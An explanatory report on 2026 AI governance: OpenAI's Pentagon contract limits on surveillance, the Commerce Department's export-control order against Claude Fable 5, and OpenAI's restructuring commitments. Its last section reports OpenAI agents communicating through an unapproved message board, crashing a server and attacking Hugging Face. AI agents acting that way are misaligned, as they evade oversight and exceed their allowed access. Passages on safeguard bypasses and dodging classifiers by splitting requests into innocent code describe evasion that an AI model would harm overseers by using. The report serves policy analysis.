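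OpenAI maintains that later changes to the law cannot loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Parties can write a contract this way, usually by stating that a rule applies as it stood on a certain date. The only full date in the published text is the directive's, 25 January 2023, and it is attached to a duty to test autonomous systems, not to the condition about human control. The text identifies the statutes only by the years in which Congress first passed them. Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 many times, and OpenAI presumably does not think the contract refers to the original version.

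The blogger thezvi (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reported that almost all the legal opinions on this point considered OpenAI mistaken. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, wrote more cautiously that the public cannot judge how the freeze would work without seeing the full agreement. Even a successful freeze would fix only the wording of the policies, and Pentagon lawyers could still reinterpret which levels of human judgment are "appropriate".

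### The March additions

OpenAI had negotiated the deal in about three days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*.

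On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences of the contract. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

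The reference to commercially acquired information is the most valuable part. The February text covered only "private information", which did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Axios. Such data had also been central to the failed talks with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to collect and analyse that data, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Transformer. Three days later, OpenAI seemed to have got much of this promise in writing.

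Tillipman doubts that the promise is as firm as it looks. She reads "consistent with applicable laws" as referring to rules that the Pentagon interprets, so the Pentagon would decide what the prohibition covers. The word "intentionally" is also a problem because the published text does not define domestic surveillance. If an analyst uses the model to study a foreign network and the model also produces profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could call those profiles incidental.

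OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but it published no such clause. As OpenAI described it, the exclusion applies to agencies, so it may not cover intelligence staff in the armed services or regional commands. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to Cyber Command when it made this announcement. The contract does not contradict the announcement because Cyber Command is a military command, but Cyber Command has worked so closely with the NSA that one officer has led both.

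### A search of purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker. The records identify devices by number, without names. An analyst wants to use OpenAI's model to find every device that was at a certain protest and work out where each one is located overnight, which would usually reveal the owner's home.

Under the February terms, the main question is whether the search is lawful. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, Transformer reports. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but that case did not involve data for sale. Fortune (2026) called the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data "murky". If the office's lawyers approve the search,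 the Pentagon would consider it a lawful purpose. The ban on unconstrained monitoring would probably not stop the search either, because the lawyers could argue that data anyone can buy is not private, and that the office's rules on who may search the data are a constraint.

Two OpenAI employees, Boaz Barak and Katrina Mulligan, insisted at the time that the agreement already ruled out this kind of use, but neither identified a clause that did so, according to Transformer. Barak said the two sides shared this interpretation, but an unwritten understanding is hard to enforce once the people who reached it have left.

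The March terms make the search much harder to justify because they specifically mention commercially acquired information. In comments that thezvi quotes, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around them. He would argue that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which concerns intercepting communications, so analysing records the office has already bought is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest following someone over time, so a single search might be neither.

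Carson still thought the new language would be an improvement if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. The argument he imagined also has a weakness, because it would give the words about commercially acquired information almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make a term pointless. The likely results for several versions of the search are below.

| Use of the purchased data | February terms | March terms |
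|---|---|---|
| The Defense Intelligence Agency searches it for Americans | Probably allowed | Barred without a new agreement |
| Another Pentagon office follows named Americans for months | Probably allowed | Barred |
| That office searches once for devices at a protest | Probably allowed | Probably barred, but open to Carson's argument |
| That office looks for foreign agents, and the results include Americans | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if the Pentagon treats the Americans' data as incidental |

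### What OpenAI could detect

OpenAI puts much of its confidence in safeguards outside the contract's text. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" of technical protections, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. It claims this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

Cloud-only deployment keeps the model on servers in a data centre. The Pentagon cannot load it onto a drone that has to operate without a connection, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The restriction prevents some uses but does not by itself detect any. A model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network. The restriction does not hinder surveillance, since an analyst would search location records on servers anyway.

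The safety stack includes classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and can block or flag those that seem to break a rule. A classifier would have a fair chance of detecting a request to list everyone who attended a protest. It would have difficulty determining whether a set of device numbers belongs to Americans, or whether the records came from a broker or a foreign intelligence operation. The analyst could also ask the model to write a program that groups locations by time, then run it on the records separately, so the classifier would scan only ordinary code. Users can also deliberately defeat such safeguards. Transformer cites UK AISI as reporting that its researchers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested.

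Someone also has to act on what the classifier flags. On a classified network, only people with the right clearance can look at the request, and they may not be allowed to describe it to colleagues at headquarters. Cleared staff also matter because they may learn things a classifier cannot, such as where the data came from in a database they help connect to the model. The February amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, The Intercept reports. But the published terms do not specify how many engineers there will be or which projects they may see. Their job is also to help the Pentagon use the system, and those who often object may be left out of later meetings.

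OpenAI presented these safeguards as stronger than Anthropic's, but thezvi reports that Claude Gov already had refusals, monitoring classifiers and engineers on site. Anthropic later told the court that it could not see or alter the copy the Pentagon was using. If OpenAI can monitor and update its system during use, that is a meaningful difference.

The published text also does not settle whether the safety stack may block a use that the contract permits, and Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if it did. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the Pentagon would not want the stack to block lawful uses. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", an approach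 that makes the safeguard depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found that the Pentagon had already asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract version labelled P00003. On 6 February, both parties had signed a separate document that appeared to accept a version with that label. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The documents do not show which account is right, but both sides agree that the Pentagon proposed the wording.

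OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it detected a violation. Tillipman points out that the use would already have happened by then. Leaving might also be difficult. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

### What other developers accepted

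On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same language and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them limits it had refused Anthropic.

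More detail is available about Google's terms, but only from a report by The Information that Reuters could not verify. According to TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

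This wording is weaker than OpenAI's March additions. "Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition, and Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) treats these limits as recommendations that the government can ignore. The human oversight condition might apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. Google reportedly has to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control of its own.

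Google had apparently wanted more limits. Two weeks earlier, *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reported that the company had proposed wording to keep its models out of domestic surveillance and out of autonomous weapons with no human involved. More than 700 of Google's employees signed a letter urging the company to refuse classified work altogether.

Less is known about the terms for xAI, which agreed to classified use in February, before OpenAI did. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," but this was a guess about a rival's terms. The documents The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no section on system oversight, but the news site was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks.

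### Whether contracts should set military AI policy

These differences support Tillipman's main criticism of what she calls "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If OpenAI's terms stop a Pentagon office from searching location data, the office can try the same search with another supplier's model. A model that reaches the military through a defence contractor may come with different limits.

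Secrecy makes contracts hard for outsiders to assess, and the parties can easily renegotiate them. OpenAI's terms improved in March after a public backlash, and Altman announced the changes on social media. Another amendment could weaken them just as quickly, and the public might not hear of it. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts need to settle questions about surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight, because a purchasing system "was never built to carry them".

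Others see more promise in military purchasing. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues that procurement can turn legal duties into design requirements. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, but they do not specify which training data or tests engineers should use. Engineers make these choices early, and changing them later is expensive. A government can therefore put verifiable legal criteria in its invitation to bid and reject any product that fails them. It can give extra credit for features such as records that let investigators reconstruct a decision. The contract can also require the supplier to accept a new legal review whenever an update significantly changes the system.

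Allenhöfer's proposal would avoid some of the problems with OpenAI's terms. A requirement to pass a specified test is easier to check than a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring, and it can apply to every bidder. But she assumes the buyer wants the safeguards. In the OpenAI negotiations, the company was asking for limits that the Pentagon had a policy of removing. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the Pentagon's January strategy treats testing and contracting rules as obstacles to waive, while the workforce that would have to judge each waiver is shrinking. Allenhöfer herself considers binding rules essential for durable and uniform standards, and regards purchasing as a complement to them.

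OpenAI argues that no single safeguard has to be perfect. A classifier might catch a use that the contract describes poorly, and an engineer might notice something that the classifier misses. Tillipman partly agrees, writing that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper because it can stop a use as it happens. But the layers are less independent than they look, because the engineers need the Pentagon's permission to be there and the classifiers protect little if officials can insist on switching them off.

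Carson noted that intelligence agencies can currently analyse commercial databases about Americans freely, so the contract's March wording, if it holds, adds a restriction that Congress had not enacted. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab. If all eight suppliers had the March wording, an office could not avoid the restriction by switching models, though the Pentagon could still renegotiate it with each company in private.

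## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5

OpenAI's contract terms apply only to how the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used trade law to restrict a model on sale to the public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June and gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

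The two products share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has extra safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

### A licence requirement for one company

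Export controls usually work through a published list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts a type of technology on the list, and every exporter has to check whether its products match. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced AI models in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced that entry.

Lutnick instead sent Anthropic alone what BIS calls an "is informed" letter, which took effect on receipt. BIS had sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

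The letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

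The order covered sending the models abroad and "deemed exports", meaning releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals. If an Indian engineer on a work visa handles a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, for example, her employer is deemed to have exported them to India.

Anthropic could apply for licences through a BIS website. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed the requirement, which would last until the department revised or withdrew it. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

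Other departments had no formal say in the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. He testified that this one had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order, because a French student in Boston was also a "foreign person". Anthropic would have had to check each user's citizenship or immigration status. Business customers made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that an American company might have built the model into its coding or sales software, where foreign employees and contractors could use it without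 logging in to Claude.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order did not forbid Americans from using Fable 5, so with more time the company might have kept it running for customers who proved they were eligible. Many people would probably have refused to send a passport, but a business could have provided proof for a short list of approved staff.

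The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### The return of the two models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder and chief compute officer, met Lutnick. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took a hands-off role; his relations with the administration had been poor since the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed the government's security concerns.

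On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The annex named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

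Fable 5 stayed offline. The less restricted model came back first, probably because officials can vet a hundred known institutions more easily than the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. The company kept coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners, so officials retained some influence over who received it even without a licence requirement. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests licensing, although the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models in his order of 2 June.

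### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier that screens users' requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the settlement has made the product less convenient for lawful users.

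According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had reportedly led the department to act.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments. Anthropic is to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a fuller version, in which it promised to:

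- give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests;
- notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs;
- set up teams and provide computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

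These promises resemble the voluntary commitments of 2023, but the government can enforce them. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments".

It is harder to tell what would count as a breach. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the order, notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. The letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's description of the terms doesn't specify how early "early access" is or how quickly it must report a jailbreak. The government could interpret these terms strictly if it wanted a reason to act.

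### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government officially justified the order by the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would get the models. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter named China and Russia among the countries of concern. Outside the letter, officials spoke more about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

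David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the most detailed version of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official had also told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

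Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do everything the bypass revealed. Anthropic later tested this claim on several weaker models, including some from its competitors. Many found the same flaws, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

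Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, so the results are not independent evidence. But its claim was specific, and the government could have rebutted it by showing one dangerous thing that Fable 5 did and the other models could not. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI's role and said only that the government makes "its own independent assessments". After the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call.

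Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers a defence of the order that does not depend on Sacks being right about the danger. If officials think a bypass could give foreigners sensitive capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access at once and settle the technical questions later. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for a pause of 18 days, and it gives no reason why models with the same capability stayed on sale.

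The order was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign one, but would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. Export-control law is better suited to another concern. Semafor reported that officials feared Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That was a reason to restrict certain recipients' access to Mythos, but it did not require withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

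Some observers suspected a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. But the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to punish the company.

### Whether the power would survive a challenge

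Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis "facially plausible" and thought it better than the Pentagon's case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In his view, much depends on whether the government claims to control the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any use of the model.

The claim over weights is the strongest, because weights are technology in the ordinary sense and anyone who has them can run the model. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer asks Fable 5 a question, so a control on them would have applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers and almost none of its users.

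To justify the rest of the order, the department would probably have to show that using a model remotely is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website.

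The House seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power, although legislators sometimes restate an existing power to remove doubt.

The department's best reply may be that selling access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a customer can put a huge number of questions to the model and train a new one on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, which is known as distillation. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. With much labor, engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes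 object code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a chatbot's answers should not count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

The third theory is that some of a model's outputs count as technology under the regulations. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some answers about hacking tools might qualify. This avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such outputs or items.

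Lawyers also questioned the order's reach. The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown called this "without precedent". The government could argue that a Chinese agent can open an account from anywhere, but that reasoning would make almost any rule about one country apply worldwide.

No court has ruled on these arguments. The known challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer in San Jose that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

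A court might well have found the ban on ordinary users unlawful, but a challenger would have had to overcome the Administrative Procedure Act's limited application to export controls and judges' deference to the government on national security. A developer also has little reason to litigate for a year when it can negotiate the return of its model in three weeks. The government may therefore be able to keep using a power whose legal basis is weak.

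### A fast order without a published standard

CAISI and UK AISI can test a model but cannot stop its release, whereas Lutnick's letter took two models off the market within hours. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass later defended the process, saying that officials had worked diligently "in just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership in AI. If a model had enabled attacks that no other model could, such an order would have been much more useful than a pledge or a test report.

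The order's main defect was that other developers could not learn from it what to avoid. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the dangerous capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether officials had told Anthropic the factual basis for their concern and let it fix the problem before issuing the order. A written finding issued with the order would have answered most of these questions.

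Lawful users had no warning and no part in the talks. TechSpot reported that Legion said each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Typical users may have been harmed less, since the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. Security teams that had used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had a stronger complaint. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the order had hurt defenders, although it was intended to stop attackers.

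The damage abroad may last longer. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Lawfare reported that a Japanese laboratory advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Foreign hospitals and banks choosing a supplier for the next five years now have to consider whether the US government might cut off their access to the product.

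In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal a few days earlier, with outside assessments of the model and protection against political favouritism. After the settlement, the company asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would also help Anthropic commercially, because the June order had restricted its models but not its rivals'.

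Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no proportionate remedies for a flaw in a model. One such remedy would have been to give Anthropic a deadline to repair the safeguards before imposing any ban. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical characteristics that worry it and publish a temporary control on any model that has them. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure, among other things, how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools, which was the main point in dispute in June.

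Kessler was not persuaded that the bureau needed more rules in general, and told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, and pointed to the president's voluntary framework as the current approach.

### The power since June

No second order against a model is publicly known, but one could exist. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public only because Anthropic announced it. Officials have still used the precedent. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread, and that developers tempted to ignore the framework now knew this. He did not name a company, but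 any developer planning a release would understand the threat.

OpenAI had already accepted limits without an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as officials had asked. It called this a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. The timing suggests that Anthropic's experience made the request harder to refuse, though OpenAI was also helping to design the new framework and had its own reasons to cooperate.

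In November BIS extended export controls to another kind of remote access by requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also lets BIS impose further requirements by "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a rule about chips and servers, so it does not restrict who may use a model like Fable 5. The rule deleted the unenforced list entry for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

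The rule nonetheless rests on a similar legal claim, that BIS can control a service even when the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for the whole rule, since the Remote Access Security Act has still not become law. If a data-centre operator sues, a court may have to decide much of the question that Legion's suit left open.

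## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

The Commerce Department had to stretch trade law to restrict Claude Fable 5, but two state attorneys general used a power that clearly applied to obtain safety terms from OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a for-profit company. When OpenAI sought a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each object on the public's behalf. In October 2025, both agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI.

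### Why OpenAI needed their assent

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who misuse its assets, so that job falls mainly to the state attorney general. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, so Jennings was acting for "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's authority came from a California charity law that also covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

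In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The PBC would have run everything, leaving the nonprofit to fund work in areas such as health care and education. According to Fortune, former employees warned in a letter that the plan would strip the attorneys general of their oversight, because attorneys general supervise charities and not ordinary companies.

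Either attorney general could have sued to stop the restructuring, though their offices do not license such changes. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported that they could complicate or potentially halt the plan. Even an unsuccessful suit might have left investors unsure for years about what they owned. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. This was probably the officials' biggest gain, and it came before they had secured any written terms.

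The attorneys general also used the review to raise concerns about ChatGPT's safety. In September 2025, after several deaths that families or officials had linked to the chatbot, they wrote that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. Bonta left it to the company to decide how to improve.

### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions.

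The most unusual term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, ignoring shareholders' financial interests and everyone else's. If delaying a model would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, for example, an ordinary board could weigh that loss against the risk to the public, but OpenAI's may not. However, the memorandum does not define a safety or security issue. A director could also argue that the mission favours an early release, because a less careful rival might otherwise reach AGI first. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause.

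The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This power originated with OpenAI rather than the attorneys general. The company set up the committee in 2024 to make recommendations, then in September removed chief executive Sam Altman from it and gave it the power to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024).

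The agreement makes the power harder to remove. The committee must stay with the nonprofit, and the PBC must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. OpenAI must notify Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority. But outsiders can't tell exactly how far that authority extends, because it depends partly on this contract and a September 2024 board resolution, neither of which is public.

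The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, one more director had to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's board decides whether a director has a compromising interest.

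OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change in who controls the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, or a material cut in the nonprofit's special rights as a shareholder. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The clause doesn't give him a veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Senior staff of the PBC must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

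### What a court could enforce

The California memorandum is a signed agreement between the attorney general and OpenAI. Neither can end it alone, and both agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle disputes. No clause gives customers, employees or members of the public a right to enforce it, so someone harmed by an unsafe release would have to bring a different kind of claim.

In Delaware, Jennings made the commitments a condition of not objecting, though her statement is not a contract in the same form. She can also sue if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties to the charity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this power covers directors who fail, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous model. The nonprofit could enforce its own contract with the PBC, but almost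 the same people sit on both boards. Large shareholders can sue if a PBC neglects its public purpose, but they have little reason to enforce a rule that disregards their interests.

A judge could easily tell whether OpenAI had published a report, appointed a director or given notice. The rule that directors consider only the mission is much harder to enforce, because Bonta would have to prove what they considered, and few boards record that they released a model to make money. A promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers is even vaguer, since almost any measure would satisfy it.

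The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty. A court could order OpenAI to do what it promised, but would probably hesitate to reverse the restructuring after new investors had bought shares. The attorneys general therefore had most of their bargaining power before they agreed to the restructuring.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but noted that the reasons and dates were unknown. The committee has been able to delay launches since September 2024, so either request could predate the agreement.

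The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an unapproved message board since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after a repair, and the attack began within days.

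The committee's remit includes model development, so it covered these decisions. But its power to halt releases was of little use, because the agents were running on models still being tested. To intervene, the committee would have had to demand better monitoring or a pause in the tests, which required knowing about the warnings. There is no public record that anyone told the committee about them, or that it intervened before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

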